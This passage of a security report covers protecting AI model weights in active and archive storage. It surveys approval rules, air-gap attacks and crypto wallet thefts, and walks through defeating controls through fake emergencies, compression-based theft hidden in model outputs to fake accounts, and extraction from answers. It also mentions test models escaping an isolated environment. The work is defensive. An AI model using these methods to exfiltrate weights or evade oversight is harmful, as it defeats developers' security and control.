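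The gain can be large if the shares are well separated. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one share within a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing at least two of three shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If the attacker needs three of five shares, the chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures don't hold if the same IT department manages the laptops on which all the holders keep their shares, because one intruder in that department's systems could collect them all.

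Splitting the key also creates a risk of losing it. Under a two-of-three rule, the developer can lose one share and still open the archive, but losing two makes the archive permanently unreadable. Requiring all three shares would protect better against theft, but the developer could not open the archive if any holder lost their share.

Secret sharing protects the key only until the holders combine their shares. The machine they use then has the whole key, and an intruder on that machine, or a holder who copies the key, can use it without needing the shares again. The holders should therefore combine their shares on an isolated machine that the active store's administrators don't control. Afterwards, the developer can encrypt the archive's data keys with a new key-encryption key and split the new key among the holders. This doesn't help if someone has already used the old key on a stolen copy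 of the archive.

### Approval by more than one person

Multiparty authorisation has a similar aim but relies on software. An employee requests a particular model, gives a reason and names the machine that will receive it. If one or more colleagues review and approve the request, the system grants temporary permission to decrypt that model. The key stays whole inside the key service. This is more convenient than assembling the holders of a split key, but whoever administers the approval system may be able to change the rule or record a false approval. A developer that uses it to protect the archive must therefore also deny the active store's administrators administrative access to the approval system.

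The rule works well against one insider. An employee who wants to sell a retired model has to recruit or deceive a colleague to retrieve it, which may expose the plan. An intruder with one stolen login has the same problem, because the same login can't both make a request and approve it.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that AI data centres require final human approval for critical actions. Their main example is deploying a new model, though the same mechanism could control retrieval of archived weights. They also count AI agents as insiders because agents act autonomously. If a developer allowed agents to approve requests, an intruder who controlled two of them could satisfy a two-person rule without any person seeing the request.

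The rule is easier to apply to an archive than to an active store. Serving machines load weights whenever they start, which is too often for anyone to examine each request. Staff might retrieve a retired model only a few times a year, so an approver has time to telephone the person who made each request. With thirty requests a day, the approver would probably start to approve them without much thought.

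Two employees who agree to steal a model can defeat the rule, because one can make the request and the other can approve it, and their request looks the same as a legitimate one. This risk grows with the number of people who are eligible to take part. Among 20 eligible employees there are 190 pairs who could release a model together, but among four there are only six. Requiring three people instead of two makes collusion harder, but it also makes a genuine request more likely to be delayed because somebody is on holiday.

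An intruder can defeat the rule without a dishonest employee's help by creating an emergency. The intruder uses the stolen login to damage the working copy of a model in the active store, then reports that customers have lost service and engineers need the archived copy at once. The approvers check, find that the outage is real, and agree. The archive then sends the weights to the active store, where the intruder already has access. The same trick could work for a retired model, with an urgent request from a court or regulator as the pretext. Approvers can reduce the risk by confirming the request through a channel the requester did not supply, and by releasing weights only to a machine they have reason to trust.

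### Enforced delay

A developer can also delay every approved request for a fixed period, such as three days, while the system notifies several people who can each cancel it. One honest person among them can then stop a theft that two colluding colleagues have approved.

The chance of catching a false request during the delay depends on how closely people watch. As an illustration, if there is a 30% chance each day that somebody recognises the request as false, the chance of catching it is about 66% with a three-day delay and about 92% with a seven-day delay. If nobody reads the notices, a longer delay adds nothing. The notices have to be sent outside the active store's email and messaging systems, where the intruder may be able to delete them.

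The requester must not be able to shorten an enforced delay, and other people must be able to end it. The retrieval times of cloud archives don't meet these requirements. The requester chooses the speed, and AWS lets them switch to a faster one during a restore. Microsoft says that on Azure, a request to move a file out of the archive tier can't be cancelled once it has started, so an employee who noticed a theft on the first day could not stop it that way.

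Delaying access to an archive conflicts with using it for backups. A company whose main product has failed can't wait three days for the weights, so developers are likely to include an emergency override, which an attacker could use by faking an emergency. The conflict is much smaller for retired and withheld models, which are rarely needed urgently. A developer could keep these in an archive with a long delay and no override, and keep backups of served models in a separate store with faster access. The faster store would be easier to steal from, but it would contain only models that are already exposed on the serving machines.

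## What can go wrong when weights move between the tiers?

Each transfer creates extra copies of the weights and opens a path between the active store and the archive. When a developer archives a model, the main danger is that copies stay behind in the active store. Retrieving a model is riskier because staff have to send it out of the archive and make it readable again.

### Moving a model into the archive

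Suppose a developer retires a model and wants to keep it only in the archive. A careful transfer has four steps:

1. Staff list every known copy of the model and look up the cryptographic hash of its weights. This is a short number computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit.
2. A machine in the active store encrypts the weights with a new data key and sends the encrypted file to the archive.
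3. On an isolated machine in the archive, staff decrypt the file, compute its hash and compare the result with the recorded one. They may also load the model to check that it runs.
4. Staff erase every copy in the active store.

The active copy is deleted last because the archived file may be damaged or its key may not work. Until then, the model is in both stores. With the illustrative yearly risks used earlier (5% for the active store and 0.5% for the archive), leaving the active copy in place for three months adds a risk of about 1.3%, as much as two and a half years in the archive.

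Forgetting to delete the old file at all is far worse, and it is easy to do because nothing stops working when the file stays where it was. Engineers may also put off erasing it in case they need the model again. For its second security level, RAND advises developers either to use technical controls to block unapproved copies or to search their networks for them regularly.

The hash is most useful if staff record it when training finishes. If they compute it only on the day of the transfer, it will match even if an intruder changed the file the day before. A tampered file could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it, which would give the intruder a foothold inside the archive. RAND lists one such flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for loading models. The flaw, disclosed in December 2023, let attackers run their own code.

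### Where copies remain

Deleting a model's main file usually leaves other copies. Large files enter and leave an AI data centre through data transfer nodes, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as gateways between external storage and the fast storage inside. The machines that run the model may then copy the weights to their own disks. A model that runs on eight servers could have ten copies on disk: one on the transfer node, one in shared storage and one on each server.

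| Where a copy can remain | Why ordinary deletion may miss it |
|---|---|
| Data transfer node | It may keep the file in case the transfer fails and has to restart |
| Cloud storage with versioning | Deleting a file hides it but keeps its earlier versions |
| Snapshots and backups | They preserve the store as it was before the deletion |
| Servers' own disks | Each server may keep the weights so that it can restart quickly |
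| Researchers' machines | The security team may not know about the copy |
| Server and accelerator memory | Software may not clear it when the model stops |
| Broken disks | The operator can no longer overwrite them |

Weights kept on researchers' machines are still a concern. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says AI developers sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common.

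Weights in memory are most exposed when several programs share a machine. RAND describes a flaw called LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, that let a malicious program read private data, possibly including model weights, from a graphics processor's memory. Memory normally clears soon after a machine is switched off, but an attacker in the room can freeze the memory chips with liquid nitrogen, which preserves their contents long enough to read them.

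Hardware in large data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If the operator returns a failed disk to the manufacturer under warranty, any unencrypted weights on it leave the data centre too.

### What it takes to erase them

Ordinary deletion removes the record of where a file is on the disk but leaves the contents there until new data overwrites them. Deliberately overwriting the file works on a traditional hard disk but is less reliable on flash drives, which spread wear by writing new data to different cells and may leave the old data in place.

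The current US guidance on erasure is by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* announcement defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A developer therefore has to decide whom it wants to stop. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three methods:

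- Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against casual attempts at recovery.
- Purging uses stronger techniques, such as erasing whole blocks of memory cells, to resist attempts in a laboratory.
- Destroying makes the disk or tape unusable, for instance by shredding or burning it.

Clearing may be enough for a disk that stays in the same guarded room and will hold other weights. A disk that leaves the building could end up in a state's laboratory, so the developer should purge or destroy it.

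NIST's new guidance no longer gives detailed instructions for most techniques. Instead, it refers organisations to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard), US National Security Agency specifications, or another standard the organisation has approved. For cryptographic erase, however, the guidance now gives more detail about which keys an organisation can use and how to erase them.

In cryptographic erase, the developer destroys the key to an encrypted file and leaves the file in place. This suits model weights well because the hard part of erasing them is finding every copy. Overwriting one copy of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, takes only about 52 minutes at 500 megabytes per second. Destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those in forgotten backups and on broken disks. It also makes stolen encrypted copies unreadable, provided the thief does not have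 the key.

The method has three weaknesses. It has no effect on unencrypted copies, such as those in a server's memory or on a researcher's laptop. It fails if another copy of the key survives, perhaps in a backup of the key service. And if the active and archived copies share a key, erasing the active copy also destroys the archived one, so the weights need a new data key when they enter the archive. Similarly, a developer that uses one key for several models can't erase one model without losing the others.

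### A one-way link into the archive

A data diode can carry new models into an archive without giving an intruder in the active store a way to read what is already there. The usual design is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at the active store's end and only a receiver at the archive's end. A stolen password or a change of settings cannot reverse the flow, because the archive's end has no transmitter.

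The diode also limits what malicious software can do if it gets into the archive inside a tampered file, because the software can't send weights or a signal that it has arrived back through the diode. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends using diodes to send monitoring logs to a separate, otherwise air-gapped network so that an intruder can't edit them.

The lack of a return path makes verification harder. On an ordinary network, the receiving computer confirms each piece of data and the sender resends whatever is lost, but an archive behind a diode can't send a request back. The sending machine has to add extra data that the archive can use to repair small errors, or send the whole file more than once. Staff in the archive then check the hash and tell their colleagues by some other means that they can delete the active copy, which stays in place if nobody passes on the message.

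A diode pointing into the archive lets nothing out, so retrieving weights requires another path. The developer could install a second diode pointing outwards, connect a cable for each approved transfer, or have staff carry the weights out on an encrypted drive. The inward diode doesn't protect weights that leave by any of these routes, so the security of a retrieval depends on who controls the outward path and how often it is open.

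RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes diodes for data centres that run models and need protection from the most capable states. These centres receive questions and send answers, so data must move in both directions. The design also divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved to behave as specified. RAND says developers could build these centres today with proven technologies, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. An archive could tolerate these restrictions more easily.

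### Getting a model out

Suppose that a researcher needs a retired model for two weeks. The retrieval might go as follows:

1. The researcher requests the model.
2. Colleagues check the request and approve it, under a multiparty authorisation rule.
3. Archive staff copy the encrypted weights to a drive or open the outward link.
4. The weights arrive at a staging area, which is storage close to the machine that will run them.
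5. The machine obtains the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory.
6. When the work is finished, staff erase the staged files and every copy made from them.

At its third security level, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve any full copying of a model. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, the system records the copying, and no more than 20 people can make copies.

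Approving a transfer doesn't help if the weights then sit unprotected in the staging area. It's safer to keep the file encrypted until it reaches the machine that will run it, because anything left on the transfer node or the staging disks is then useless without the key. A developer could more simply decrypt the weights in the archive before sending them, but every machine along the way would then handle a usable model.

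Erasing the active copies afterwards matters more than how long the weights stay in the active store. On the illustrative figures, two weeks there raise the model's risk for that year from 0.5% to about 0.7%. If staff forget to erase the copies, the risk rises to around 5% in every following year.

Some requests don't require the weights to leave the archive. RAND suggests that engineers could work freely with a model on an isolated computer, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. A researcher studying a retired model could run it there and take out only notes. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but more expensive and harder to scale than the alternatives. It also warns that small hidden devices may become harder to detect. For an archive that gets a few requests a year, one such room may be affordable.

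### How attackers have crossed air gaps

If staff carry weights in and out on drives, an air-gapped archive still exchanges data with the outside world, and attackers have exploited such exchanges. ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) built to attack air-gapped networks. The frameworks spanned about 15 years, and all of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap.

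Most of these attacks worked in roughly the same way. The attackers infected an internet-connected computer, often through a malicious email. When an employee plugged in a USB drive, the malware copied itself onto it. The employee later plugged the drive into an isolated computer, where the malware ran, either automatically through a software flaw or because the employee opened a disguised file. It searched for files and copied them to the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, the malware there sent the files to the attackers. In rarer cases the attackers used no connected computer and seem to have relied on someone at the site to handle the drive.

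RAND reports that Agent.btz, which infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 and led to the creation of US Cyber Command, came from a USB device found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. Attackers were still using USB drives after ESET's review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal that used them to steal information from air-gapped European government systems at least three times.

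About half of the malware frameworks in ESET's review could send data out but not receive new commands. That would hinder a spy who doesn't know what an isolated network contains. It matters less to someone stealing weights, who could program the malware in advance to copy the largest files.

The size of the files is a bigger obstacle. The malware would need 25 trips to steal a model the size of Kimi K3 on a 64-gigabyte USB stick. At 100 megabytes per second, the stick would also have to be plugged in for more than four hours in total. Staff might notice this, but a retrieval gives the thief a much better opportunity because the drive is supposed to carry terabytes. An eight-terabyte drive sent out with one such model has room for four more. Archive staff should therefore compare the amount of data on the drive with the size of the approved model before the drive leaves.

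ESET found no confirmed use of the more exotic methods of moving data across an air gap, although researchers have demonstrated many of them. RAND lists methods that send data as ultrasound from a computer's speakers or as radio signals from its internal cables. These are generally too slow to send a full set of weights, and many experts consider stealing one this way infeasible, but they could still send an encryption key.

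ESET's review shows which route attackers have used, but not how often air gaps fail. It covers only publicly known attacks and does not count the air-gapped networks that attackers tried and failed to enter. Detection is also slow, because security companies learn about new malware from reports that their software sends back, and isolated computers send none. Several of the frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. ESET attributes all 17 frameworks to advanced persistent threats (well-resourced groups, often working for states), which suggests that an air gap keeps out most ordinary criminals. All of the frameworks attacked Windows, so none would have worked unchanged on an archive running another operating system, but a state that wanted the weights could write new malware.

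An air gap may also fail without an attack. One expert RAND consulted said that unintended communication events happened about 300 times a year on classified US networks that run automated tests of their isolation. RAND doesn't say whether this means 300 on each network, which would be almost one a day, or 300 in total, which would be three a year on each if there were 100 such networks. These events are not necessarily thefts, because an attacker would have to be ready to use the connection when it appeared. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI found that an environment it had thought isolated was not, when models under test there reached the internet.

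An archive that was isolated when it was built may not stay isolated. RAND recommends placing software inside the protected network that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If it succeeds, there is a gap in the isolation. Staff should also refuse to make exceptions in emergencies. At RAND's highest security level, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical system that has stopped working.

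### Hot and cold wallets

Cryptocurrency companies have much more public experience than AI developers of moving valuable data between online and offline storage. A public ledger, the blockchain, records how many coins belong to each address. The owner spends coins by signing a transaction with the address's private key, a secret number typically 256 bits long. Anyone who has the key can spend the coins, and nobody can reverse the payment.

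A hot wallet keeps the key on an internet-connected computer, which can sign payments automatically. A cold wallet keeps it on an offline device. Staff prepare a payment on an ordinary computer, transfer it to the offline device for signing, then return it to the ordinary computer and send it to the blockchain. Exchanges, which hold and trade coins for customers, commonly keep a small share of the coins in hot wallets for daily withdrawals and the rest in cold wallets, which they use to top up the hot ones.

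Any malicious program on an online computer may be able to steal a key from a hot wallet. In RAND's example from 2018, code that stole bitcoin and wallet keys got into a widely used software package. The code was downloaded eight million times before anyone discovered it nearly two months later.

On 26 January 2018, thieves took about 58 billion yen (roughly $530 million) of the cryptocurrency NEM from the Japanese exchange Coincheck, which had kept its customers' NEM in a hot wallet. Coincheck reported that March that malicious emails had infected employees' computers, through which the thieves reached the company's network and stole the private key. A cold wallet would have blocked this route because the key would not have been on a machine that the thieves could reach from an employee's computer.

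The exchange Bybit did use a cold wallet, but it lost far more when thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens on 21 February 2025. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that released coins only after several people had signed. At the time, Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from it to an online wallet, using a web application from another company, Safe.

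Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that investigated for Bybit, found that the thieves had planted malicious code in Safe's application. The signers saw an ordinary transfer on their screens, but the code had replaced it with a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet's program. Once the signers had signed it, the thieves emptied the wallet. Sygnia found no sign that the thieves had broken into Bybit's own systems, and Safe said they had got in through the computer of one of its developers.

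The thieves waited for a legitimate transfer and changed what the staff were approving, so they never needed to take the private keys out of cold storage. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same application to show them what they were signing. RAND describes a simpler version of the trick from 2022, in which a malicious software package replaced a cryptocurrency address with the attacker's when a user copied it.

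These two cases can't show how much safer cold wallets are. That would require figures for thefts from each kind of wallet, and the best-known statistics group thefts differently. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed 43.8% of the value stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys, but this category doesn't distinguish keys kept online from those kept offline. Bybit accounted for about 44% of the more than $3.4 billion that Chainalysis counted as stolen in 2025, so any division of that year's losses between the two kinds of wallet would depend heavily on how one classifies the Bybit theft. The coins were in cold storage, but the attack succeeded through an online application.

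Even if stolen value were clearly divided between hot and cold wallets, comparing their risk would also require knowing the share of coins held in each. If cold wallets held 95% of all coins and accounted for half of the value stolen, a coin in a hot wallet would be 19 times as likely to be stolen as one in a cold wallet.

### How far the comparison with weights holds

The most important difference is that retrieving a model takes the weights themselves out of cold storage. An exchange can spend coins while their key stays offline, because only a signature has to come out. The closest equivalent to a cold wallet would be the isolated room in which researchers run an archived model and take out only their results. Ordinary retrieval is more like copying the private key to an online computer, which an exchange with a cold wallet tries never to do.

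A cryptocurrency exchange can also divide its coins, so if it keeps 5% in a hot wallet, a thief who breaks into that wallet gets at most that 5%. A developer can't serve customers with 5% of a model, so a model in use has to be entirely in the active store.

Stolen coins visibly leave the owner's wallet. Coincheck discovered its loss on the day of the theft, and anyone could follow the coins on the blockchain afterwards. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer could check its archive every day and find every model there with the right hash, even if all of them had been copied. To notice a theft, it has to keep reliable records of who read which file and how much data left. Because copying is harder to detect, the known thefts of weights may be only a fraction of the real number, whereas large cryptocurrency thefts rarely stay secret.

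Limits on outgoing data can protect model weights but not a private key, because weight files are far larger. At 100 bits per second, a thief could send out a 256-bit key in under three seconds, but a model the size of Kimi K3 would take nearly 4,000 years. However, the data key for an archived model is typically also only 256 bits long, and a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only that key to read the weights. The developer should guard it as carefully as an exchange guards the key to a cold wallet.

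The Bybit theft is still a useful warning for retrieval, because approvers of a model transfer also rely on what a screen shows them. The screen might show an old model going to an isolated research machine while the software sends a withheld model to a server the intruder controls. Approvers can guard against this by using a separate device, with software from a different supplier, to check the file's hash and the receiving machine's identity. Encrypting the weights so that only the approved machine can decrypt them would add protection, provided the approvers have confirmed that machine's key themselves.

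## How can weights leave the active tier?

A developer can't archive a model that customers are using, so its weights are readable on many machines for as long as the service runs. Retrieving an archived model makes its weights readable on only one approved machine for a few weeks. An intruder may copy the active weights from a machine running the service, a researcher with permission to read them may take a copy out, and a customer may be able to rebuild part of the model from its answers.

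### Weights in use

While a model is in service, its accelerators read the weights from their memory for every token the model produces. Jain and colleagues explain that decrypting the weights at each read would slow the chips far too much, so the weights stay in memory unencrypted. Encrypting the files on disk does not protect this copy.

A large model also needs many accelerators. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would fill at least 34 of the 46-gigabyte cards that Jain and colleagues used in their tests, and a developer with many customers runs many such sets, often in other companies' data centres. Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which an attacker could get at the weights without breaking into the serving software:

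- Another computer in the same data centre, running a modified driver, reads the accelerators' memory over the PCIe bus, which connects a server's main processor to its accelerators.
- An accelerator rented by a different customer reads its neighbours' memory through the fast network that links them.
- Someone in the building attaches a recording device to the bus and captures the weights as they load.

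Researchers have demonstrated attacks from the first and third positions. These attacks work because serving software puts weights in large unbroken blocks, usually in layer order, so a thief who has only the raw bytes can work out where each layer begins and ends.

### Scrambling the memory

CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues propose, removes the pattern by loading the layers in random order and scattering the weights across memory in two-megabyte pages, which it can rearrange from time to time. It also fills idle bus capacity with dummy traffic to slow copying. The serving software records where each page is, so the model runs normally, but a thief without that record gets the pages out of order.

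To test this, Jain and colleagues copied the memory of an accelerator and tried different orderings of its contents until one gave a known correct answer. They recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Their test of the recording attack is weaker evidence because they simulated the recording device and used a small two-answer classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

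CloakLM has little effect on speed. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in the model's answers when CloakLM rearranged the memory once every 1,000 or more rounds of computation. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion.

The eight-hour test may overstate how well CloakLM protects weights. The dummy traffic lengthened the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a short delay for an intruder who can stay for weeks. Once the thief has copied the pages, they can spend months elsewhere trying to put them in order. Instead of trying one ordering after another, they might find a better method, such as matching pages whose numbers have similar statistics. Jain and colleagues say they want to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model, not to make it impossible,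 but an eight-hour test can't establish that.

CloakLM also assumes that the serving machine is secure. An intruder who controls its operating system can read the record of where the pages are. CloakLM therefore helps against a neighbour in the data centre or a technician with a probe, but not against someone who has stolen an administrator's login.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing, which processes data in a protected region of a chip, can stop some intruders that CloakLM can't. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. It encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the accelerator, and prevents the cloud company's software from reading the accelerator's memory.

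How much this protects weights depends on what the developer runs inside the region. RAND recommends that the region generate the encryption key for the weights, never release it, and run only signed code that the developer has audited. That code should output only the model's answers. An intruder with an administrator's login could then switch the model off, but couldn't read its weights unless the audited code had a flaw.

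RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although RAND did not consider it ready for production use on accelerators. Two years later, in *AI Security Priorities*, experts still ranked its introduction fourth in importance among AI security measures. Jain and colleagues estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10–20%, and say most services run without it.

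Some attacks remain possible even when a developer uses confidential computing. Nvidia's version controls who can read the accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. Someone who attaches a probe to the hardware, or bypasses the controls through a firmware flaw, may still be able to read them. CloakLM could make those weights harder to use, and Jain and colleagues suggest combining it with confidential computing.

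The protected region is also limited in size. The largest that Jain and colleagues describe covers one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. If a model runs across several racks, confidential computing doesn't encrypt the traffic between them, and a single machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group.

RAND suggests going further and building a sealed device that holds the weights permanently. The device could run the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further), but would have no function for outputting the weights, even to the developer's own staff. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* ranks designing and building such a device eighth in importance, so in 2026 it was still a research goal.

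### Researchers who can read the weights

A researcher with permission to read the weights doesn't have to get past any of these protections. RAND therefore recommends that nobody have direct read access, and that staff work with the weights through a few functions that the security team has checked. Two functions could be enough for fine-tuning. One runs the model on an input and returns the output of its last layer. The other takes the corrections that training calculates for that output and works backwards through the model to calculate the corresponding corrections for the input.

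Such functions have to be very narrow. If one returns a single weight on request, a researcher can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. It's just as dangerous to let researchers choose their own loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. A thief could define the loss as one weight and read that weight's value from the result.

Some research doesn't fit these restrictions. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights. Researchers can do this work either in the isolated room described earlier, where they can do anything but take data out, or on a connected machine that accepts any code but limits how much data it sends back.

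### The arithmetic of output limits

RAND suggests keeping the connected machine's total output per year below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. It gives a possible limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. RAND also describes this limit as about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second, so RAND may have confused bits with bytes.

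RAND's other suggestion is much looser. It would give each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and set a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but all 50 accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of the model and 60 times the 1% target.

A thief wouldn't need the full terabyte either. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will take only four bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the stolen copy would be 250 gigabytes, and 50 colluding users could remove it in five months. Fifty researchers probably couldn't keep such a plan secret, but an intruder who controlled the system that manages their accounts could use all the quotas without recruiting anyone.

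To keep the combined total for 50 accounts to 1% of a terabyte per year, the developer would have to reduce each account's quota to about 17 megabytes a month. As a safety margin, RAND also recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. That would reduce the quota to about 1.7 megabytes a month, enough for tables of results and a few charts, but not for large files of internal measurements.

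### Compressing weights to steal them

How large that margin should be depends on how far a thief can shrink a model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work immediately and at full speed. A thief can accept a file that barely works until they have repaired it with further training. The method has four steps:

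1. On the victim's server, the thief divides each layer's weights into small groups.
2. A clustering program finds a short list of typical groups and replaces each real group with the number of the most similar entry. If each group has eight weights and the list has 256 entries, for example, each entry number takes eight bits, or one bit per weight.
3. The program subtracts this approximation from the real weights and compresses the difference in the same way, up to four times.
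4. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the approximate weights and trains the model on ordinary text to restore its abilities.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
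| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold compression with almost no loss, but the model they refer to, the smaller one at 1.15 bits per weight, is compressed closer to 14-fold. Training to repair the compressed model used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text on which Alibaba originally trained it. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

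The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. However, Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so it's unclear whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more repair. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They base this only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run the full tests of the model's abilities, so the 160-fold figure is not established.

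Even 14-fold compression would weaken RAND's quotas. A one-terabyte model compressed to 1.15 bits per weight would take up 72 gigabytes, which 50 accounts could remove in about six weeks. Under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, removing the same file would take about 20 years.

### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues also calculated how long it would take to steal a model from a server that answers the public. They assumed that the intruder already controls the server and can read the weights, but that the developer limits outgoing traffic to what customers need and checks that it looks like normal answers. Without those defences, the intruder could send out the 3.6-terabyte model in their example in eight hours over a one-gigabit connection. With them, the intruder has to hide pieces of the weights inside answers to fake customer accounts. The time in days is

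T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits that each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

For the example, Brown and colleagues assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 32-fold compression, 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. These figures give the following times:

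| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, compression raises a thief's chance of stealing the weights from a text-only service from about 0.25% to 83%. The type of output matters more than compression. Adding one image per day cuts the time needed for the theft by a factor of about 50, because an image contains far more data than ten pages of text.

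These times depend on uncertain assumptions. The 200,000 fake accounts are 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, which is the most that Brown and colleagues think a thief could run without arousing suspicion. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years. The detection chance is also a guess. If it were 1% a day, the thief's chance of success in the text-only case would fall from 83% to 15%. The formula keeps the detection chance constant however much the thief does, although compressing the weights takes heavy computation that the developer might notice. The 32-fold compression is slightly more than the highest level in the Qwen2 tests, at which the smaller model lost 8 points.

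### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights that might hinder theft or make it easier to trace. The first was extra training to make the weights look more random, and so harder to compress, but it increased the cost of compression by only 3–10%.

The second defence was to transform the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. But a thief who knows about this can use a standard mathematical procedure to convert the pieces to a common form. Brown and colleagues did this with little computation for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder.

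The third is a watermark, which makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a hidden 128-bit message, such as when and where the developer made that copy. It doesn't prevent theft. Adding the message took a tenth of a second per layer, and Brown and colleagues could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove it, and heavy compression might erase it.

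A developer with two stores could watermark the archived and active copies with different messages, and might then be able to tell which store a leaked file came from. The developer would need to record a separate hash for each copy.

### Do output limits work?

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

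Both sides may be right about different systems. A strict limit on output is practical on a research machine, where the useful results are often small. A public service sends out far more. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, a text-only service with 100 million daily users produces three terabytes of text a day, nearly the size of the whole model. A limit on total output low enough to prevent theft would leave the service unable to operate.

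RAND proposes dividing the service into protected installations, each with its own limit on outgoing data enforced by hardware, such as a low-capacity cable. It suggests a limit of about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 3.6-terabyte model, this would be 180 gigabytes a year, or roughly 490 megabytes a day. That is enough to send ten pages of text each to about 16,000 users a day, or to only about 320 if each user also received an image.

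An intruder who controlled one such installation would need five years to extract a four-bit copy of the model, even if they used the entire limit and left customers without answers. But the same weights are on many machines, and an intruder who controlled 100 installations and took a different part of the model from each could finish in 18 days. Limits therefore work best when the servers send out only text and the developer can prevent an intruder from spreading between them.

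Brown and colleagues suggest that services with images and voice can keep the limits low by generating these on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text. In their example, this would raise the time an intruder on those servers needs to steal the weights from 3.7 days back to 188.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Some attackers need only a customer account. In model extraction, they calculate parameters from the answers that a model gives. This is easy for a very simple model. Suppose that a classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns a probability p according to the formula

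ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

A customer who enters (0, 0) learns b from the answer. Entering (1, 0) gives w₁ + b and entering (0, 1) gives w₂ + b, so three queries are enough to work out the whole model. Brown and colleagues cite 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues, who recovered the exact weights of a classifier of this type through its public interface.

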